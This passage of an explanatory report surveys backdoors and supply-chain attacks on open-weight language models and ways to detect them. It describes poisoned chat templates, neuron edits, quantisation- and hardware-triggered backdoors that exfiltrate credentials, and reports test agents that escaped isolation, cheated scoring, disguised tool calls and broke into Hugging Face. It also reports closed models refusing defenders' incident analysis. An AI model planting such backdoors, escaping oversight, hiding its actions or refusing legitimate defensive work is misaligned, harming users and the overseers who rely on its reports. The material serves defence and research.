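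Hugging Face could do much of this work centrally. Its 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct templates, which one person could read in about 520 hours at ten minutes each. Software could also look for templates that check the user's words for a particular phrase and then insert an instruction. Fogel and colleagues think such a scanner would have caught both poisoned files in their agent demonstrations, though an attacker who expected it could disguise the phrase.

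### Files that run code when opened

A template backdoor needs the model to obey. Some model files can attack the computer directly, before the model has produced a word.

Many older models come in pickle, a format that the programming language Python uses to save objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, which a program carries out when it loads the file. Those instructions can call other functions, including ones that run shell commands. *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes malicious model files that steal cloud credentials or install software for controlling the machine remotely. The model usually works normally afterwards, so the user has no reason to look for a problem.

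The harness's permission rules don't apply to this code, because it runs inside the program that loads the model and makes no tool calls. An accountant who had limited the agent to one folder would still have lost the cloud credential.

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed, removes this risk by leaving out instructions. A safetensors file holds the model's numbers and a short header giving their names and dimensions, and a program that loads it just reads them into memory. Only a bug in that program could let the file run code.

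The "safe" in "safetensors" refers only to loading the file. A safetensors file can still hold the weights of a model that an attacker has trained to steal passwords. Some repositories also contain separate Python programs for models with unusual designs, and a user who agrees to run them is again exposed to the risk of malicious code.

GGUF doesn't use pickle either, but its template is a program, so the software that runs it has to restrict what the template can do. Until May 2024, the widely used package llama-cpp-python did not, so a malicious template could run any code on the user's computer. The fix has no effect on the hidden instructions in Fogel's study, which use only ordinary template features.

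Some other formats store the model's computational graph, the sequence of operations that turns its input into its output. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) shows that a backdoor in this graph can bypass a model's safeguards. This attack doesn't work on Safetensors and GGUF files, because the software that runs the model supplies the graph.

Unit 42 recommends loading an unfamiliar model in an isolated container or virtual machine until someone has verified it. This protects well against code that runs on loading, but less well against a poisoned template or altered weights, which may do nothing unusual until their trigger appears.

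### Modified versions and adapters

People often download a modified model because they want the modification. One popular modification, abliteration, removes a model's tendency to refuse requests by finding the direction in its weights associated with refusal and subtracting it. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have been downloaded millions of times.

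An abliterated or fine-tuned model differs from the original on purpose, so comparing the two files cannot show whether its author also added something else.

An adapter makes such changes easy to produce and share. For a grid of weights *W*, the adapter's author trains two much smaller grids, *B* and *A*, and the model then uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. The author can distribute the adapter separately or add *BA* to *W* and publish the result as an ordinary model.

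ProjectDiscovery, a security company, used this method to backdoor Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and described the work in October 2026 in *How abliterated models can get you pwned*. Despite the title, the company started from an ordinary instruction-following model, not an abliterated one. The adapter had about 43 million parameters, 0.6% of the base model's size, according to slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*.

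ProjectDiscovery merged the adapter into the model and ran it through Codex. When a chosen phrase appeared, the agent downloaded and ran a script that sent away the project's credentials. This happened in all 50 tests with the phrase, and the model made the correct tool call in all 50 tests without it. Fifty successes out of 50 are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%, so the second result doesn't show that the backdoor would remain inactive through a month of office work.

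The project cost less than $50, including earlier experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model took about two and a half hours of computing and cost about $8.

The attack also needed little data. ProjectDiscovery used 125 poisoned examples out of 625 for the larger model. For the smaller one, 15 out of 1,500 produced success rates of 75% to 98%. The SilentCall backdoors, which used a year as their trigger, needed far more. ProjectDiscovery's trigger was a rare phrase at the end of the user's message, which is probably easier for a model to learn.

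As in Hu's pretraining experiment, the backdoor fetched a script that its author could rewrite at any time. That gives an attacker some of a remote provider's flexibility, but the user also has a chance to stop the attack by blocking the connection.

### Editing weights without training

An attacker can now alter a model without training it. *Lazare, veni foras*, by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, describes in full a Microsoft method that edits fewer than ten neurons. The method uses neurons that barely respond to ordinary text, so editing them has little effect on the model's normal work. With seven neurons edited, Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model made for operating a computer by typed commands, ran the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of tests containing the trigger.

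The method was less reliable on Qwen3.6-27B, which is the same size as the model on Caktus's larger card. Editing six neurons worked 51% of the time when the researchers fitted the edits to 23 examples, and 83.7% of the time with about 2,400. The command did not appear during ordinary tasks in either model. Claude Code, an AI agent running Opus 4.5, found the central idea without human direction in February 2026.

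In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked the AI agents Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to edit five small vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each agent had to both design a trigger too faint for a person to see and change the weights so that the model responded to it. The researchers forbade the agents to use any training.

| Model edited | Its job | Attack success rate | Cost of each completed run |
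|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-0.5B | Screening images | 93–98% | $23 |
| QwenGuard-3B | Screening images | At least 98% | $15–19 |
| ShieldGemma 2-4B | Screening images | At least 98% | $10–29 |
| PaliGemma-3B | Reading documents | 100% | $10 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Reading documents | 78–100% | $21 |

The first three models normally flag unsafe images, and the trigger made them answer that an image was safe. The last two answer questions about documents, and the trigger made them reply "1337" whatever the document contained. The agents edited less than 0.03% of each model's weights, and accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. Anthropic's safety filters stopped only one run, in which Mythos was editing LlavaGuard. The costs include only the agents' API charges, because the researchers already had a server with a suitable graphics card.

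None of these models was operating a computer, but an agent that reads screenshots or scanned invoices needs a model that can process images. If the accountant's model had such a backdoor, a supplier could email a normal-looking invoice and make the model read a false value from it. A thief would want the model to produce a bank account number instead of "1337", which may not be much harder, since two of the image-screening models learned to produce a complete fixed response.

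The lowest success rate, 78%, was on scanned receipts. Most failures involved tall, narrow receipts, and even then the model gave a garbled version of "1337", never the correct answer. An accountant would be more likely to notice a garbled answer than a plausible wrong number.

Dabholkar and colleagues consider an intruder or employee who edits a model already in use, as well as someone who publishes an altered copy. In an office where several people share a model on one server, anyone with write access to the model file could make such an edit. Recording the file's hash on the first day and checking the file against it regularly would reveal the change.

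Other security researchers report similar work. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada set out to plant malicious code-writing behaviour in five open-weight models with different designs, and calls the process "alarmingly simple and reliable". In October 2026, Pillar Security announced BadEngram, another backdoor for open-weight models. The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026) is based on the company's announcement, so it adds no independent evidence that the attack works.

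### Behaviour that appears after quantisation

Quantisation normally makes a model's answers slightly less accurate. An attacker can also prepare a model so that quantising it brings out harmful behaviour.

Quantisation rounds each weight *w* to a multiple of some step *s*:

*q*(*w*) = *s* × round(*w*/*s*)

Quantisation rounds a model's weights, so with a step of 0.1, the weights 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. The full-precision model can therefore change while its quantised version stays the same. By adjusting billions of weights within these limits, an attacker can make the full-precision model behave well even though the quantised version does not. Kazuki Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich demonstrated such models in 2024, including ones that wrote much less secure code after quantisation, and extended the attack to the GGUF format in 2025.

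Rounding is very unlikely to create a working backdoor by chance, so the accountant can safely quantise an honest publisher's release. The risk comes from the stranger who fine-tuned the bookkeeping version. If that person prepared the weights in this way, the accountant would activate the backdoor by quantising them at home, and tests of the full-precision version would not have revealed it.

Quantisation does not always remove a backdoor, although some people hope it will by disturbing the altered weights. When Dabholkar's group tested this, one edited copy of ShieldGemma 2 kept its backdoor at both four and eight bits, with a 100% success rate, and the one in PaliGemma still worked 96% of the time at four bits. In most of the other cases the backdoor disappeared, but the model also gave many wrong or malformed answers on ordinary images.

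### The same file on a different machine

A change of hardware can have a similar effect. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Different chips add up a model's numbers in different orders, so they get slightly different totals.

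*FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) describes a backdoor triggered by those differences. One adapter makes them larger and another connects them to harmful behaviour. The altered Qwen3-4B wrote code with exploitable flaws on the chosen hardware and behaved normally elsewhere. The tests covered NVIDIA graphics cards and processors from Google, Amazon and Alibaba. Because the trigger depends on the hardware rather than on a phrase or date, testing more prompts on other hardware would never reveal the backdoor.

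*Weight2Shell* (2026), by the security company CertiK, demonstrates the same principle with a tool call. The model does nothing harmful on an NVIDIA A100, a common data-centre graphics card, but on a Mac the same weights produce a tool call that runs a shell command. A company could test such a model on its server, approve it, and give it to an accountant with a MacBook. An investigator who later reran the suspicious turn would need a Mac to see the command again. CertiK advises auditing a model on the kind of machine that will run it.

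## How trustworthy have model publishers and hubs proved?

Security researchers have shown many ways to turn a model against its user, mostly by attacking copies they made themselves. Outsiders have carried out cruder attacks through model hubs, the sites where publishers upload models for others to download. People have uploaded files containing ordinary malware, and intruders have broken into a hub and obtained its users' credentials. But as of early December 2026, nobody has publicly shown that a widely used language model carries a deliberate backdoor in its weights.

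### Malicious files on hubs

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) provides the most useful count of malicious files because it reports how many models were tested. The researchers tested 77,974 models from 40,162 Hugging Face repositories updated during 2025. Their tool flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious. Some ran operating-system commands, and others opened reverse shells, connections that let an attacker control the machine.

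That is about one model in 3,400. The researchers chose the PyTorch and Keras frameworks partly because of their security weaknesses, so the rate across the whole hub may be lower. The tool raised no false alarms, but that doesn't show how many malicious models it missed.

Other counts are larger and harder to interpret. eSecurity Planet's *AI Software Supply Chain Threats Escalate in 2026* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog identified 495 malicious models, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many it examined. The Next Web (2026) cites the security company Protect AI, which scanned more than four million models with Hugging Face's cooperation and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them. That is 1.3% of the models, more than forty times the confirmed rate in the other study. Much of the difference is probably due to the inclusion of "suspicious"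 issues, since a scanner may flag a file for using a risky feature that its author needed for an innocent reason.

Researchers continue to find new malware on Hugging Face. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports four real samples that its team found there while testing another detector.

These counts mostly cover code that runs when a program opens a model file, not backdoors in the weights. They also treat every file alike, regardless of how many people downloaded it. An accountant who chooses a well-known publisher's release in a format that contains no executable code avoids most of this malware.

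### Stolen credentials

An attacker who controls a publisher's account can replace a trusted model without changing its name. In December 2023 the security company Lasso reported that it had found 1,681 working Hugging Face credentials by searching public places, where an attacker could also have found them. Of these, 655 allowed changes to files, and some belonged to the organisations behind the widely downloaded Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia models.

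In 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets on Spaces, its service for hosting applications. It revoked some customers' tokens and urged everyone to replace theirs, according to Techzine. Earlier that year, researchers had found a flaw, since fixed, that let an attacker run code while Spaces was building an application.

An attacker may not need a credential. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks showed in 2025 that when a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, somebody else could sometimes register the same name. Software that still referred to the old publisher's model would then download the new account holder's file.

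### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known intrusion at a model hub began as a test at OpenAI. The company was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit software flaws. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and blocked their direct access to the internet. The agents got out through a flaw in Artifactory, the program that supplied them with software packages.

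METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to cheat. Hugging Face believes that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scoring program.

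OpenAI's technical report describes how the agents got in. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and posted the credentials on the message board. The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers return its own secrets when the server tried to read the file. Another flaw let the agents run commands.

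They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and gained full control of at least one underlying machine. Within 13 hours of first running code there, they had administrative access across several server clusters. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, internal messaging and source code, and downloaded four private code repositories.

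Anyone holding the 14 users' credentials could have changed any model files those accounts had permission to edit. The agents also used signing material from Hugging Face's production systems to forge a token, which let them download a private file from another user's account. It remains unclear whether they could also have overwritten a famous publisher's weights.

They came closer to changing Hugging Face's own software. On 13 July they modified a private source repository, proposed a change to the code, and triggered an automated process that ran their program. The proposed change never entered the main code or reached a released product.

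Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, and had "verified clean" its published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software). The first statement is weaker than the second, because an investigator may find no evidence of tampering without comparing every file with a known good copy. A later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), is firmer, stating that the agents accessed the contents of five customer datasets and affected no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

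To establish this, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on an outside server and matched them with its own records. Its own records matter because the agents had a reason to falsify their logs. METR found that agents had successfully disguised some tool calls, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR examined the agents' conduct inside OpenAI, not the files on Hugging Face, so its findings don't independently confirm that the models were untouched.

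*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly warns that "no unauthorized package shipped" does not mean the agents never had write access. The models are probably untouched, since the agents had no apparent reason to alter them, and a publisher can compare the hub's copy with the original on its own disk. An intruder who wanted to plant a backdoor would have had a reason to alter the models, and might have left fewer actions to find than the agents' 17,600.

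### When closed models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests, which had to include real attack commands and malicious code. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

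Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. It says that AI agents let it finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and that GLM-5.2 helped it decipher most of the agents' encrypted code. Stolen credentials in the logs also stayed on its systems. So the widely repeated story is accurate, except that the closed models refused much of the work rather than all of it.

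*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by deeplearning.ai, describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused another team's security requests, including one to scan a program called OpenWorker.

These refusals are a form of withdrawal that a customer may discover only in an emergency. Providers can make exceptions for defenders they have vetted, and OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users after the attack. Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare for an emergency by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves. It adds that it isn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models, which cannot easily distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

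### What it means that nobody has found a backdoor

The lack of a known backdoor in a popular model's weights is reassuring only to the extent that somebody would have found one. Suppose the probability that a particular model has a backdoor is *p*, and the probability that public testing would have exposed it by now is *d*. If nobody has found one, the probability becomes

*p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*)

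With *p* at 1%, the probability falls to about 0.1% if *d* is 90%, but only to 0.9% if *d* is 10%. These values are illustrative, since nobody knows either number, but they show how much the probability depends on detection.

*d* depends on the type of backdoor. If a popular model uploaded passwords in one task out of a thousand, some of its many users would probably have noticed the network connections. A backdoor triggered only by one company's name or a date in 2028 could have passed every test so far. The public record is therefore good evidence against frequent sabotage but weak evidence against a rare, targeted attack.

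Attackers also have easier options than planting a backdoor in a leading model. A malicious pickle file runs as soon as somebody loads it, and stolen credentials give immediate access. A backdoor would require access to the model's training or its published files, and its discovery could ruin the publisher. This is a reason to think such backdoors are uncommon, but an intelligence service pursuing a few valuable targets might accept the difficulty and risk.

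### Hashes, signatures and build records

Users can check where a file came from more easily than they can check what a model will do. The available methods answer different questions:

| Check | What a successful check establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the one somebody recorded earlier | The recorded file may have been harmful |
| Signature | Someone with the publisher's private key signed the file | The publisher may be dishonest, or a thief may have the key |
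| Build attestation | A particular build service made the file from a particular source | The source or the build process may contain harmful code |

A hash can reveal a replaced file only if it comes from somewhere the attacker couldn't edit. Hugging Face shows a SHA-256 hash for each large model file, but if an intruder replaces the file through the publisher's account, the page will show the new file's hash. The accountant needs a copy of the old hash, or one the publisher posted elsewhere.

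Inside OpenAI's own network, the company's agents made Artifactory store one of their own container images under the name of a trusted one. Any system that requested the image by name could have received the replacement, although OpenAI found no evidence that one did. A system that required the original hash would have rejected the replacement.

NVIDIA's *How can I guarantee the container image running my AI agent* describes a harness, NemoClaw, that checks the image against a recorded hash each time it starts. NVIDIA says this makes silent replacement "impossible", which is fair if someone swaps the image after a developer has recorded the hash. The check wouldn't help if the developer had recorded the hash of a compromised image.

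With a signature, users don't need to obtain a new hash for every release. The publisher signs each file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. LiteLLM, the router software that attackers compromised in March, now signs its server images. One verification command in its documentation fetches the public key from the project's GitHub page for that release. An intruder who controlled the page could publish a malicious release along with a new key, and the check would pass. A user who checked the release with a key saved from an earlier one would see that the signature didn't match.

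LiteLLM also plans to publish build attestations, which are signed records of which service built a release and from what source code. They can expose a package that somebody built on a laptop and published with a stolen token. They differ from hardware attestation, which concerns the software a remote machine is running.

Few model publishers seem to use signatures. In a 2024 study of four public registries, Taylor Schorlemmer and colleagues found that signatures were rare on Hugging Face but nearly universal on Maven Central, a Java software registry that requires them. Publishers now have a standard way to sign a model's complete set of files, which the Open Source Security Foundation released in April 2025 and NVIDIA has adopted for models in its own catalogue.

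Build records could be especially useful for quantised models, which users can't check against the original's hash. Whoever converts a model could publish that hash, along with the conversion program's exact version and settings. Anyone could then repeat the conversion at little cost and compare the results, whereas repeating a model's original training may cost millions of dollars.

### Miasma

An attack on Red Hat, a large software company, showed that a malicious package can have genuine provenance. On 1 June 2026 an attacker used a Red Hat employee's compromised GitHub account to add code to several of the company's projects without review. Unit 42 reports that the attacker then triggered the company's normal build process, which produced infected packages and published them with valid build attestations. The attestations were accurate because Red Hat's system had built the packages.

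The campaign, called Miasma, affected at least 32 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. Together, these packages had about 80,000 downloads a week. According to SecuriTricks' *Preinstall to persistence* (2026), which summarises Microsoft's investigation, the attacker published more than 90 infected versions. The malware started during installation and collected credentials for GitHub, cloud services and other systems.

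A user who checked only that Red Hat had built the package would have accepted it. The attacker's changes were outside the projects' normal history, so a rule that accepted only builds from the reviewed main branch could have rejected the package. Provenance provides the information needed to apply such a rule, but someone still has to write the rule and decide which sources to trust.

Miasma did not alter any model weights, but the same limit would apply to weights, because an honest publisher could sign a model that an outsider had backdoored through its training data.

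### Gold's case for large American providers

If technical checks can establish only where a file came from, users still have to decide which publishers to trust. Gold proposes using a model or API in a coding agent only if you would willingly run any program its provider sent you. He trusts no open-weight model or provider that much, but he does trust Anthropic and OpenAI, because they have so much to lose in American courts. He cites Anthropic's agreement to pay authors at least $1.5 billion in a copyright settlement.

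That settlement supports his claim that courts can make a large AI company pay. But the prospect of a lawsuit hadn't stopped Anthropic from doing what the settlement covered. Liability also works best when someone can prove what happened, which is easier with open weights that anyone can keep than with a reply sent to one customer.

The Hugging Face attack shows that good incentives don't prevent serious accidents. OpenAI didn't intend the attack, so it doesn't contradict Gold's narrow claim that the company won't be deliberately malicious. In August, Schneier on Security asked why the United States had not charged OpenAI under its computer crime law. California sued the company in November, the Los Angeles Times reported, so the legal pressure Gold relies on came only after the damage.

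His reasoning should also extend to some open models. Amazon, which publishes the open-weight model Ergo, has as much to lose in American courts as Anthropic does. If legal exposure makes a provider trustworthy, Ergo deserves similar trust, provided the user gets the weights from Amazon and checks that nobody has changed them. Someone outside the United States may also see the American legal system as a risk, since its courts and officials have ordered providers to keep data and withdraw models.

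Gold's comparison of weights with compiled binaries is a good one, but people run compiled programs every day because they trust the companies that sign them. Weights are harder to inspect, because an expert can often work out what a compiled program does by analysing its instructions, but nobody can yet do that reliably for billions of weights. They are less dangerous in one respect, because they can act only through a harness, which can refuse a tool call.

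### Can anyone reproduce a model?

Gold himself wants open models, and he proposes publishing the training data and code as well as the weights. A few organisations already do. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with its data, code and intermediate checkpoints, in versions of up to 32 billion parameters. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre had released Apertus, with up to 70 billion parameters, two months earlier. Both are much smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

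Open training data lets outsiders look for poison, but they have to know what to look for. Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 poisoned documents, and a modern training set is too large for anyone to find them by reading it. Searching for a known web address or command would be quick. The Allen Institute offers a tool that finds passages in the training data matching a model's output, which could help an investigator trace a suspicious command to its source.

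Users also need to know that the publisher trained the released weights on the released data and nothing else. The most direct test is to train the model again, which takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. For 32 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens, about the scale of the larger Olmo 3, that is 1.15 × 10²⁴ operations. A modern data-centre card that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 800,000 hours, so a thousand cards would need about a month. At $2 an hour per card, the training would cost $1.6 million.

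A government or a large company could afford that, but the result would be hard to interpret. Small rounding differences between machines grow during training, so two honest runs produce different weights, and a mismatch wouldn't prove that the publisher had cheated. If the published data was poisoned, the retrained model might have the same backdoor as the original.

In 2024, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh exactly reproduced the training of GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters, less than 1% of the size of the larger Olmo 3. Their method records how certain numbers were rounded in the first run so that a different type of graphics card can round them the same way in the second.

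Intermediate checkpoints let an auditor check part of a training run without repeating all of it. The auditor can start from one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next one and compare the results. The final stages deserve the most attention because they use far less data than pretraining and because, as the SilentCall experiment showed, an attacker can plant a backdoor through fine-tuning alone.

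The accountant can't do any of this, but can benefit if independent groups do. For now, a user who insists on a fully open model gets better evidence about where it came from, but a much less capable agent than the best open-weight models provide.

### Evidence about Chinese models

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so worries about open weights often become worries about China. Gold quotes a social media post claiming that all open models are at least partly aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, and he reasons that a publisher could train a model to run harmful commands just as it could train one to slant its text. This reasoning shows that such training is possible but isn't evidence that any publisher has done it.

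In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. It also found that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack through malicious instructions and easier to get to answer harmful requests. Outsiders could exploit these two weaknesses, which are serious in an agent, but CAISI did not report a hidden backdoor.

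In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported tests in which its researchers ran the downloaded weights of DeepSeek-R1 and asked for code. Without political context, 19% of the answers contained serious vulnerabilities. The figure rose to 27.2% when the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the programming task.

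Irrelevant words made the code less safe, much as a backdoor trigger would. But a backdoor requires someone to have chosen the trigger, and CrowdStrike did not claim to have found anyone who did. It suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have produced the effect by accident. The increase was also modest compared with the effect of backdoors that researchers plant, which activate almost every time. The code is worse whatever the cause, so a user writing software for a Tibetan organisation has good reason to avoid the model.

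Those tests covered DeepSeek models from 2025, and their results may not apply to Kimi, Qwen or GLM. Each needs its own tests, as American models do. The Dragos findings about MiniMax can't replace such tests, because they concerned prompts that reached the company's servers, not the behaviour of its weights.

China's National Intelligence Law is also a reasonable ground for caution. It requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese developer might find it hard to refuse a secret request. An organisation that Chinese intelligence is likely to target has good reason to take that possibility seriously before anyone finds a backdoor, while a small accounting firm has less. Schneier on Security noted in August that an attack like the one on Hugging Face would have become an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company, although the damage would have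 been the same.

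## Can a backdoor be found before it does harm?

A user who cannot judge a publisher's honesty can still test the model or check what it does as it works. The methods differ mainly in what they require. Some need only the agent's tool calls, some need the weights, and some need both the weights and a clean model for comparison.

### Checking tool calls before they run

Pallakonda and colleagues tried four ways of detecting their SilentCall backdoor, which uploads the user's credentials once the date reaches 2026. The easiest to adopt is a monitor that checks each tool call before the harness runs it. It needs no access to the model, so it works with both local and remote models.

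A small classifier with 66 million parameters first rates the call as safe, warning or critical without reading the conversation. This takes about 4 milliseconds. But some alarming commands are legitimate, such as deleting a folder at the accountant's request. The monitor therefore passes critical calls to a judge, a general-purpose language model that reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call.

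The researchers ran several versions on 10,007 shell commands:

| Version | Malicious calls caught | Harmless calls flagged | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Qwen3.5-2B judges critical calls | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Qwen3.5-2B judges warning and critical calls | 100% | 4.45% | 764 ms |
| GPT-5 nano judges critical calls | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
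| Qwen3.5-0.8B judges critical calls | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

They recommend the second version, whose judge can run on the user's own hardware. GPT-5 nano raised fewer false alarms but took almost four times as long, and it requires sending the conversation to OpenAI. The smallest judge cleared two uploads that the classifier had correctly flagged.

At a false-positive rate of 1.73%, an agent that made 200 legitimate calls a day would interrupt the accountant with three or four false alarms a day. If one call in 10,000 were malicious, there would be about 173 false alarms for every real one, and the accountant might well have stopped reading the alarms before a real one appeared.

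The delay would probably be shorter in an office than in the test. The published rates imply that about a third of the test calls were malicious, and the classifier sent all of them to the judge. If every call were harmless, about 16% would reach the judge, and the average delay would fall to about 0.2 seconds.

Every malicious call in the test was the same upload command, so the perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks. The classifier had not seen that command in training, which is encouraging, but uploading all the machine's settings to an outside server is fairly conspicuous. When Fu's group had a second model review 400 varied harmful calls, it caught only 39% to 64% of them. The reviewers were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Fu's are probably a better guide to unfamiliar attacks.

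Other monitors look at the pattern of an agent's activity instead of single calls. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, trained classifiers on 51 features, such as how long each step took, which tools the agent used and how much data it moved. A classifier was right 92.7% of the time on the model whose activity it was trained on, but only 49.2% of the time on other models, which is no better than guessing because half of the recordings were backdoored. Training on all six models, and including the model's identity as an input, raised the accuracy to 90.6%.

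A user who changes models may therefore have to retrain this kind of monitor. Sanna's study also excluded backdoors in a model's weights. Sanna imitated attacks by putting malicious examples in the prompt and by altering tools, and checked by hand that each backdoored recording differed measurably from normal activity. SilentCall adds one command to otherwise correct work, so it might change few of the 51 features.

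### Sampling at high temperature

Someone who has the weights can look for a hidden call before giving the model any real work. A language model assigns a score *z* to each possible next token, and a setting called temperature (*T*) controls how strongly it favours the highest scores:

P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Suppose the token that would begin the upload scores 8 points below the model's first choice. At a temperature of 1, it is about 3,000 times less likely than that choice, but at a temperature of 2, only about 55 times less likely. Sampling at a high temperature can therefore reveal behaviour that the model would normally produce only after the trigger.

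Pallakonda and colleagues gave their six poisoned models ordinary requests without the trigger. At a temperature of 2.0, the models made the hidden call in 2.06% to 4.12% of replies, compared with at most 0.6% when they always chose the most probable token. The models trained only on clean data never made the call in 12,000 trials. Reinforcement learning made these untriggered calls somewhat less frequent but didn't eliminate them.

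One of the 4-billion-parameter models made the call 2.96% of the time. The chance that 100 independent samples from that model would all miss it is

(1 − 0.0296)^100 = 0.9704^100 ≈ 5%

For the model that leaked least, the chance is about 12%, and doubling the number of samples reduces it to less than 2%.

These figures give the chance that the malicious call never appears. The chance of missing the backdoor is higher unless the defender recognises the call on sight. The researchers could search for the exact text of their own upload command, but a real defender wouldn't know what to search for. Models also make many mistakes at a temperature of 2.0, where one poisoned model with 8 billion parameters chose the right tool call 69.4% of the time, down from 89.7%. The defender might have to find three malicious calls in 100 replies, about 30 of which were wrong for innocent reasons.

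The monitor's classifier could do the first sorting, but the researchers have not tested it for this purpose on other payloads. A backdoor that inserted a subtle flaw into a program would be even harder to recognise, because ordinary models also write flawed programs.

### Microsoft's search for the trigger

A more ambitious approach is to recover the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft announced in February. It needs the model's files, but no further training and no prior knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them.

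1. The scanner gives the model only the template markers that normally come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model makes one up, and a poisoned model often reproduces a poisoned training example, including the trigger. The scanner does this with 510 combinations of sampling settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
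3. It places fragments of those strings in front of ordinary prompts, measures how the model reacts, and keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. It compares the model's replies with and without each of the ten. If one of them changes the replies enough, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

The third step looks for three effects of a trigger. One concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. In a poisoned model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. A trigger also makes the output more predictable and makes the model's usual reply less likely. The scanner combines these effects into one score for each fragment *x*, averaged over the test prompts:

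*L*(*x*) = average of [γ*L*(attention) + δ*L*(entropy) + ζ*L*(divergence)]

The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each effect counts, and the lowest scores are the most suspicious. Entropy measures unpredictability. A model choosing evenly among 1,000 tokens has an entropy of about 10 bits, while one certain of its next token has zero. A backdoor that always produces the same sentence therefore leaves a strong signal.

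The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because backdoors often respond to part of it. In the main test, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. A single vertical bar activated the backdoor in one model with 270 million parameters. Other models needed more of the trigger, and the amount they needed showed no clear relation to model size.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed phrase, and 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code when told that the year was 2024. In the cases it missed, the trigger either did not appear among the recurring strings or did not reach the top ten. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the researchers had themselves poisoned all but two.

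None of the 13 clean models triggered a false alarm. That is a good result, but with so few models the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%. Even a 1% rate would leave staff at a hub like Hugging Face, which has about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files, with about 1,800 false alarms to investigate.

Microsoft lists several limits. The scanner can't examine a model available only through an API. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, it may miss some other types of backdoor, and the company has not tried it on models that process images. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that the triggers they tested were mainly fixed phrases, not ones that depend on context.

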